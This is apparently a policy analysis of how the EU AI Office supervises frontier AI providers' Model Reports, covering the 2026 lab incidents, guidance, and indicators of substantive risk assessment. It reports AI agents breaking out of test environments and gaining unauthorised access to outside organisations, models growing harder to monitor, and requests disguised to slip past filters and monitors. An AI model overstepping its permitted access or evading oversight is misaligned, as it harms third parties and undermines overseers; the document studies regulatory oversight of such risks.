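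#### The incidents of summer 2026

The next requests came after AI agents got out of test environments. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic said a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

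By November the Commission wanted more detail. According to a Commission spokesperson cited by Uuk, officials were asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. They also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

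#### Reacting to incidents or judging reports

Most of these steps are reactions. Nobody outside the Commission knows whether it would have sent the October requests if the agents had stayed in their test environments. But two of the later questions are relevant to the quality of assessments.

One question is how the companies changed their risk assessments. A provider can't answer this properly without explaining what it had expected before the incident and why it was wrong. The AI Office could use the break-ins much as the Commission used the faulty chargers in the Temu case. If a provider had rated it very unlikely that a model would attack outside systems, and the model then did so, officials would have independent evidence against the rating. A provider could still avoid the question by listing new procedures, such as stricter isolation of its test machines, and officials would have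 to notice that it had not explained the old estimate.

The other is about monitoring, and no publicly known accident prompted it. OpenAI itself described the difficulty in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, so the Office is following up on what developers have found as well as on what has gone wrong. This is the best sign so far that the Office reads for substance. It also shows developers that a candid disclosure can bring a formal question, which could make them less candid next time.

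Supervision that starts from incidents will miss risks that don't cause any. When an agent breaks into a company's systems, it leaves traces and the victim complains, but a model that answers questions slightly worse in one dialect than in another produces no event that anyone would report. The rules may not cover even dramatic failures. OpenAI did inform the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that providers may have no duty to report future incidents.

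The cases could also end without any judgement on a report. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models broke out during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, while some lawyers doubt that the law covers them. The Commission can point to Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. If the dispute goes to court, judges may spend years deciding whether the AI Act applies to testing, and providers would learn little about what counts as an adequate risk estimate.

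### Staff, tools and guidance

The Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up the AI Office in 2024. That total includes people who work on research funding, support for European AI companies and other parts of the AI Act, so it is only an upper limit on the number who might read Model Reports. The Office's tasks have also grown. PPC Land notes that an amendment to Article 75 of the AI Act made the Office solely responsible for AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines.

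Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms pay the Commission a yearly fee for their own supervision, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The AI Act has no such fee for model providers, so the AI Office has to compete for money in the general EU budget if it wants to hire more engineers. It also has to recruit them from the same small pool as the companies it supervises.

The Office has gained some help. Mätzler lists a lead scientific adviser for model testing, a complaints tool, a channel for companies that build on a provider's model, and a whistleblower tool. The whistleblower tool could matter a good deal when reports are thin. TikTok's screen-time tests became known through American lawsuits, and an employee who knows that an AI provider left out an unfavourable test now has somewhere in the EU to report it. The Office can also consult the AI Act's Scientific Panel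 of independent experts. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, almost four months after enforcement began.

Several think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell think this falls short. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they argue that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and test results. The signatories campaign for stricter AI rules and do not measure the Office's present capacity, but their basic point is hard to dispute. Officials can cheaply buy chargers and send them to a laboratory, whereas they would need about 41 hours of the model's working time and experts who can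 recognise a successful attack to repeat OpenAI's test of Astra on a web browser. They would probably also need a version of the model that does not refuse the task.

#### Guidance on who is responsible

The Commission has published some guidance on the Code, and the most detailed recent example is about organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from 28 October, interprets the part of the Code on who inside a company manages systemic risk. Providers must assign four jobs:

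- *oversight* of how the company assesses and reduces risk;
- *ownership*, which means managing the risks themselves;
- *support and monitoring* of that work;
- *assurance*, an independent check on whether it is adequate.

They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The guidance interprets the Code's requirements based on their wording, context and purpose, and compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities and a detailed checklist for assigning the four jobs.

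Edelman and Waldman would expect this style of regulation to produce a checklist of roles, which a provider could complete without learning anything more about its model. But providers describe these roles in their Frameworks, where procedures belong, and a clear division of responsibility can indirectly improve the Model Report. If one named manager is responsible for a risk and has a right to all the information about it, it is harder for the company to claim that the writers of its report did not know about a test, and the AI Office knows whom to question.

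The Office has also held a workshop on who should count as a qualified and independent outside evaluator. The resulting report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, concerns a weakness in the Code, which lets a provider go ahead without outside testing if it can't find anyone qualified. Clear criteria would make it easier to check a provider's claim that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

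Neither document sets out how a provider should estimate the probability of a harm, or when a justification for accepting it is good enough. The AI Office has been more prescriptive about the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk AI systems must carry out from December 2027. It has drafted a template for them and invited those users to try it out first. For systemic risk, providers still have mainly the Code's wording, just as platforms had mainly Article 34 when their first assessments were due. The Commission's DSA guidelines on elections and minors came later.

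### How early cooperation can lower the standard

Early contact helps only if the supervisor uses it to ask for stronger reports. In the first year, officials may accept a weak report because they want to build trust or don't yet know what a strong one looks like. The provider then uses the accepted text as a model for its next report, and its competitors do the same once their lawyers and consultants have exchanged information. When officials later object, the companies can ask what has changed. This is a small-scale version of the process Edelman describes, and it can happen without bad faith on either side.

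If the Commission's findings against Meta are correct, Commission officials received four annual reports in which the risk of scam advertisements stayed much the same. They opened proceedings in April 2024 and asked questions, but they did not say publicly that the assessment itself was inadequate until December 2026. Until then, a compliance team at Meta could easily have concluded that the assessment was acceptable.

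Evidence from the AI Act's first year is mixed. The law requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the model's training data, and the Commission supplied a form for this. Euractiv reported that many companies nevertheless published only sketchy information or none. If cooperation did not get companies to fill in a form, it is unlikely to have got them to write a frank estimate of catastrophic risk. But within weeks of gaining its powers, the Commission contacted the developers that had not published the form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

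The other is the set of documents OpenAI and Anthropic handed over after the break-ins. The Office found them inadequate, even though the duty had applied for more than a year and these are two of the best-resourced providers. Either the companies had not learned what the Office expected or they had chosen not to supply it. The documents were about incidents and were not Model Reports, so they may not reflect the usual standard. The Office's response is more encouraging, because it rejected the documents and used its formal powers to ask again.

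As far as is publicly known, the AI Office has not yet rejected a Model Report. Providers wrote all their first-year reports, from August 2025 to August 2026, when the Office could not punish a poor one. If it accepted thin passages, providers will probably reuse them for the older models that must comply by August 2027, and officials would then have to reject text they had already accepted.

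## Signs that would show which outcome is emerging

Providers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, so the AI Office should already have successive versions to compare. Only someone who reads the full reports can judge directly whether they show how large a risk is and what effect the safeguards have. Eight signs would give indirect evidence, and outsiders could see some of it.

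| Sign | If reports are becoming compliance documents | If reports are substantive | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reused between reports | Findings barely change | Methods stay the same, findings change | AI Office; anyone, for system cards |
| Safeguards with a measured effect | Few | Most of the important ones, including those that work poorly | AI Office; partly the public |
| Launches changed by an assessment | Every model passes the first time | Some launches are late or limited, or need extra safeguards | The public sees the change, the AI Office can check the reason |
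| Thresholds moved after a result | They rise or lose their numbers | They stay put, or the provider justifies the change with evidence | AI Office; the public, for published frameworks |
| Incidents the last report foresaw | The incident matches no scenario and the risk rating stays the same | The incident matches a scenario, or the provider explains its mistake | AI Office; the public, if someone discloses the incident |
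| Tests that outsiders can repeat | Nobody can tell what the company ran | Others get similar results | Outside evaluators, AI Office |
| The supervisor's questions | Is there a section on this risk? | Why is this estimate right? | AI Office and providers |
| Reports sent back | None, or only for missing sections | Some, for weak estimates, and the next version is better | AI Office and providers |

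Observers should apply the signs to each risk separately.

### Text carried over from the last report

A program can measure how much text two reports share by listing every distinct sequence of eight consecutive words in each. The overlap is the number of sequences found in both reports divided by the number found in either. Two writers rarely produce the same eight words in a row by chance, so a shared sequence usually comes from copied text.

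In a hypothetical example, last year's report has 12,000 distinct sequences, this year's has 13,000, and they share 10,000. Counting the shared sequences only once, the two reports contain 15,000 distinct sequences. The overlap is 10,000 out of 15,000, or 67%.

That figure means little unless readers know which passages the company copied, because two very different reports could produce the same hypothetical 67%. A provider that repeats a test should describe it in the same words, since new wording would make readers wonder whether the test had changed.

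| | Overlap in the methods | Overlap in the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Stable methods, new findings | 7,800 of 8,200 (95%) | 2,200 of 6,800 (32%) |
| New methods, old findings | 6,200 of 9,800 (63%) | 3,800 of 5,200 (73%) |

The first report looks like a normal update. In the second, the provider changed its testing methods but reached nearly the same conclusions in nearly the same words, so an official should ask why.

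Small edits can hide copying, because one changed word breaks up to eight sequences. A provider that only replaced the model's name throughout an old report would seem to have written a lot of new text. An analyst should therefore replace names, dates and version numbers in both reports with the same placeholder, but leave the test results unchanged, since a changed result may be the only new information. Cross-references also lower the overlap. The Code, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, allows a provider to refer to information it has already sent and does not require it to redo parts of an assessment that are still appropriate.

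The platforms' reports could provide a baseline. Open Terms Archive (2025), a project that tracks changes to online companies' documents, began collecting them because nobody could verify whether a company had altered a report after publishing it. The project's *DSA Systemic Risks Reports Archive* now has text versions of the reports for most designated services, many covering 2023 to 2025. A researcher could use it to measure how much of YouTube's text carries over from year to year, which reviewers have so far judged by reading.

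The collection has some gaps. For example, Zalando's site blocks automatic downloads. Tables and images also often convert badly, which is a problem when the figures are in the tables. There is no such archive of Model Reports, so outsiders would have to compare system cards instead. Comparisons between companies also need care, because any company can copy METR's (2025) sample framework, which is in the public domain.

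### Safeguards with a measured effect

This sign is the share of safeguards in a Model Report for which the provider compares results with and without the safeguard. It is the sign most closely tied to the forecast, because it directly shows whether readers can tell if a safeguard worked. A comparison counts in the provider's favour even if it shows that the safeguard had little effect. OpenAI's finding that a workplace policy barely reduced Astra's harmful actions is more useful than an unsupported claim that the policy works.

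The share can overstate how well a provider has tested its safeguards, because the provider could measure the five that are easiest to test and leave out the one that its release decision depends on. It is therefore better to check first the safeguards that the justification for release relies on.

The share can also be unfairly low, because providers often stack several safeguards and test them together. Suppose a filter on its own stops 90% of dangerous requests and a monitor on its own stops 80%. If their failures were unrelated, only 2% of requests would get past both. But a request disguised well enough to get past the filter may also get past the monitor, so up to 10% could get through. One test of the whole stack would measure the actual rate, but two separate tests would score higher in a simple count.

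### Launches that an assessment changed

Under the Code, a provider may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If a provider takes this rule seriously, some of its models should fail their first assessment, and their Model Reports would then contain an initial risk estimate, the safeguard added and a second estimate. If ten models in a row passed at the first attempt, either the provider's engineers had built in the safeguards early or the assessment could never have stopped a release.

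The public can see when a company delays a product or limits access to it. For example, OpenAI at first let only a group of testers use Astra for advanced security work. The reasons for such decisions are harder to establish, because a company short of computing power may also limit access and call it a precaution, and a company with a late product may prefer to attribute the delay to safety.

The AI Office can check the order of events to judge whether a risk assessment influenced a model's release. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and supply this information on request. If managers set the launch date and terms of access in March, and neither changed when the safety team finished its estimate in May, the assessment probably had little influence. It probably had some influence if the terms changed a week after a bad test result.

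### Thresholds that move

A provider whose model scores close to a threshold can add safeguards or change the threshold. A changed threshold should appear in the Framework's changelog, but recent evidence suggests that developers leave out a lot when they describe their revisions.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks and compared successive versions one commitment at a time. For eight of the revisions, the developer had published a changelog or announcement that he could check against the text. These eight revisions contained 392 substantive changes. For 64% of the changes, the developer's account did not show which way the commitment had moved, and for 30% it did not even indicate the kind of commitment affected.

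When developers changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document 75% of the time. They also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to just under half. Developers' accounts of their changes were less likely to identify a weakened commitment than a strengthened one.

Developers often removed the numbers from their thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework once described a dangerous level of automated research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An evaluator could at least try to test whether a model doubles the pace of research, but without a number, the company decides what counts as "substantially" faster.

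Zhu used AI models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no other person coded the documents independently. He stresses that silence does not show an intention to conceal. His study covers standing frameworks, not Model Reports, and he can't say whether two-thirds is high compared with other regulated documents.

Companies can have good reasons to move a threshold. A test may turn out to be too easy, or new research may show that the old limit had little to do with real attacks. Timing helps distinguish these changes from those made for convenience. A threshold raised after a model scores close to it but before the model's release deserves more suspicion than one raised six months before anyone has tested the model. Outsiders rarely know the date of the result, but the AI Office can ask for it.

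The Office also receives every version of each signatory's Framework, so it could repeat Zhu's comparison for all signatories. Zhu recommends that developers list each material change and its direction. A marked-up copy would be enough, and Anthropic already publishes one for most revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, though not for the largest one.

### Incidents the last report had foreseen

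After an incident, an official can check the provider's last Model Report for a similar scenario. The Code makes this easier by requiring an analysis of the incident's root cause, including any safeguards that failed. The provider must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But it can leave the root cause for a later report, and it has up to 60 days after resolving the incident to send the final one.

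One incident doesn't prove that an estimate was wrong. If a provider gives each of 20 unrelated scenarios a 5% chance of happening within a year, on average one of them will happen, so a year with one incident would be consistent with the estimates. It would be more worrying if the incident matched none of the 20 scenarios, or if the provider kept its ratings afterwards without giving a reason.

A provider could also try to look far-sighted by listing as many possible accidents as it can. Officials should give credit for a scenario only if the provider estimated how likely it was and did something about it.

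A company with no reported incidents may have had some that it didn't report. Herbosch notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a repository of shared software. It also hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. He attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the law requires companies to report. The number of reported incidents may therefore rise when a company becomes more open, even if its models are no more dangerous.

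### Tests that outsiders can repeat

The Code requires model evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. A provider can show this by having an independent group repeat a test, or by securely giving the AI Office what it needs to repeat the test itself. If officials can't rerun a test because the report omits the instructions given to the model or the number of attempts, even a precise score is of limited use.

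Outsiders can already run some tests themselves. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 public benchmarks, which they sorted under the Code's four specified risks. They reworded each item in four ways and also placed it in a simulated workplace conversation. They gave each model two safety scores, one based on all its answers and one based on its worst answer to each item.

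The second score was 14 to 37 points lower, depending on the model. A provider that reported only the average could be accurate and still hide how the model behaves when a user happens to choose a phrasing it handles badly. A good report would therefore explain how the provider combined its results.

This tool can't replace a provider's own tests. It relies on public benchmarks, which models may have seen in training, so the researchers reword the questions and leave the original wording out of the final score. A human reviewer compared a sample of the reworded questions with the originals and found that only 83% still tested the same harm. In a small survey, only 10 of 21 users clearly felt that they understood what the scores do not represent. The most informative tests for biological weapons can't be public, because the questions would help an attacker.

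Papers by outside evaluators could be the best public check on a confidential Model Report. After a model's release, the Code requires the provider to give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as an earlier one. If the evaluators follow the provider's disclosure rules, the provider normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

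When outsiders can't repeat a provider's result, the provider isn't always at fault. It may have updated the model since the test, or the outsiders may have used the model less skilfully. Outsiders can also repeat a result perfectly even when the test is useless.

### What the supervisor asks and sends back

The British regulator Ofcom has already judged risk assessments under the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to rate their risks of illegal content and, where relevant, harm to children. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) covers 104 records from the first year and describes "notable issues" in how companies carried out the assessments. According to the summary in *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025) by the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity that campaigns for stricter rules, one major platform rated itself low-risk for every harm it analysed.

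Ofcom's response is close to what a demanding AI Office would do. Resolver, which sells risk-management services, reports in *What Ofcom’s Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments* that Ofcom had substantive concerns about 11 providers' approach and asked five to reconsider how they had rated their risks. All of them sent a revised version or more information. Questioning whether a risk is really low addresses the content of an assessment, whereas the charity's complaint that two-thirds of platforms had not named a person responsible for the assessment is about procedure. A named person can still be useful when officials have questions.

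It is too early to tell whether the second versions were better or just longer. In April 2026, Ofcom asked 30 providers for more than 70 further assessments, due by the end of July, and comparing them with the first year's would help to answer that. The equivalent for the AI Office would be to compare a Model Report from before an official objected with one from after. It would be a good sign if the later report added a test result rather than just more pages on governance.

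A low number of returned reports could mean that the reports are good or that officials are lenient, and a high number might only mean that providers kept forgetting attachments. The AI Office's questions to providers are a better guide to how carefully it reads the reports, but outsiders know little more than the questions' topics. If the topic is monitoring, for example, the Office may have asked only whether the company has a monitoring policy, or it may have asked how many attacks the company's monitor missed.

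### A public list of judgement calls

Several of these signs are hard to interpret without knowing which choices a company made. The public taxonomy of value judgements that Martino Lena proposes would help. It could follow the Code's stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release.

She thinks a first version could start from public documents. The three decisions she discusses might produce entries like these:

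- *Scoring a test*: does a refusal count as a correct answer, a wrong one or neither?
- *Deciding on release*: how much harder to monitor may a new model be than the last one?
- *Choosing outside evaluators*: who gets access before release, and who can refuse it?

With such records, officials could see that one company counts refusals as correct while another leaves them out, and adjust the scores before comparing them. They could also see when a company changed how it counts refusals. If a company stopped counting them as correct just as its adjusted score approached a threshold, the change would matter as much as moving the threshold.

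Companies could still fill in the taxonomy with boilerplate such as "we took a precautionary approach". But an empty answer to a narrow question is easier to spot than an empty paragraph in a long report, and officials could compare all the companies' answers to the same question.

### What confidentiality hides

Outsiders can follow launches, published frameworks and some incidents fairly well. Unless someone discloses the information, they can't count the measured safeguards in a Model Report, compare its successive versions or find out whether the AI Office sent it back. Some secrecy is reasonable. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a trade-off between openness that helps people hold companies to account and secrecy that keeps dangerous details from attackers. That may justify withholding the phrasing that defeats a filter, but it hardly justifies withholding the number of reports the AI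 Office has sent back.

Providers may publish more than the Code requires, and can give the AI Office a Model Report through a public link. If they don't publish more, the public gets at most a high-level summary. If the summary contains figures, the full report probably does too, but a summary without figures doesn't show that the full report lacks them.

A formal request for documents is unlikely to get much further. In September 2023 a journalist asked the Commission for X's first DSA risk report. The Commission refused because it presumed that disclosure would harm X's commercial interests. It later presumed that disclosure would also harm the Commission's own investigation. It never checked page by page what it could release. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) found this to be maladministration, but the Commission did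 not change its position. The case took more than two and a half years, and X published a redacted version of the report in the meantime. The Ombudsman argued mainly that the DSA requires platforms to publish these reports, and that argument would not apply to a full Model Report.

Legal disputes may reveal more. In January 2026, the US House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's reasons for fining X, in a document that Republicans said they had obtained under subpoena, according to Marsh and Seiling (2026). American courts and committees could also try to subpoena a Model Report from an American provider. If the Commission rules against a provider, its decision could quote the passages that officials found inadequate. Its findings on Temu described what was wrong with that company's assessment.

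An employee's disclosure through the AI Office's whistleblower tool would inform officials first, and the public only if a case followed. Answers to formal requests for information also stay with the Office.

Evidence from lawsuits and whistleblowers is a biased sample, because people leak reports that hide something and rarely leak good ones. Three bad Model Reports exposed this way would show outsiders that bad reports exist, but not how common they are.

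The AI Office could solve much of this by publishing totals, such as how many reports it received, how many it returned and what share of safeguards had a measured effect. Members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, could ask for these totals there. Uuk reports that the Forum heard an enforcement update from the Office on 16 November 2026. One of the Forum's new co-chairs, Laura Lazaro Cabrera, had criticised the Code's treatment of fundamental rights.

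### Weighing several signs

How much a sign should shift an observer's opinion depends on how much more likely it is under one outcome than under the other. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the AI reports are as likely to repeat the platforms' failures as not. The observer then sees that the findings hardly change from one report to the next, and judges this twice as likely if the failures are being repeated. The numbers in this example and later ones are illustrations, not estimates.

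Imagine 100 possible futures, 50 of each kind. If the sign appears in 40% of the futures with repetition and in 20% of the others, it appears in 20 and 10 of them respectively. Repetition is true in 20 of those 30 futures, so its probability has risen from 50% to 67%. (That this equals the text overlap calculated earlier is a coincidence.)

A second sign, also twice as likely under repetition and independent of the first, would appear in 8 of the 20 futures with repetition and in 2 of the 10 others. Repetition would then occur in 8 of those 10 futures, or 80%. A third sign of the same strength would raise the figure to 89%, so a few modest signs seem to produce near-certainty.

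The signs are rarely independent, because one cause can produce several of them. If a provider's safety team is too small, it will run few new tests. Its findings will then change little, it will have measured the effects of few of its safeguards, and outsiders will have few results to repeat. Counting these as three separate signs would overstate the evidence, since all three come from the same staff shortage.

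Suppose the second sign is a low share of measured safeguards, which often accompanies unchanged findings whichever outcome is true. If it appears in 12 of the 20 futures with repetition and in 5 of the 10 others, seeing it raises the probability of repetition from 67% to only 71%. If it always accompanied unchanged findings, the probability would stay at 67%.

Hearing nothing about returned reports is only weak evidence that the AI Office never returns any, if people would probably keep quiet about those it did return. Suppose the chance of hearing nothing is 90% if the AI Office never returns a report and 80% if it returns some in private. Someone who began with even odds and heard nothing should then put the chance that it never returns reports at only 53%.

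A single strong sign can outweigh several weak ones. A provider that only wants to satisfy a checklist has little reason to report that its main safeguard often fails. If such a disclosure were five times as likely when reports are substantive as when they are not, it would lower the probability of repetition from 80% to 44%.

It therefore makes sense to look for signs with different causes. Unchanged text depends mainly on the provider's staff, a failed attempt to repeat a test depends partly on outsiders, and an incident depends partly on luck. Even these signs can be linked, because a strict AI Office might push providers to run more tests, rewrite their findings and give outsiders better access at the same time.
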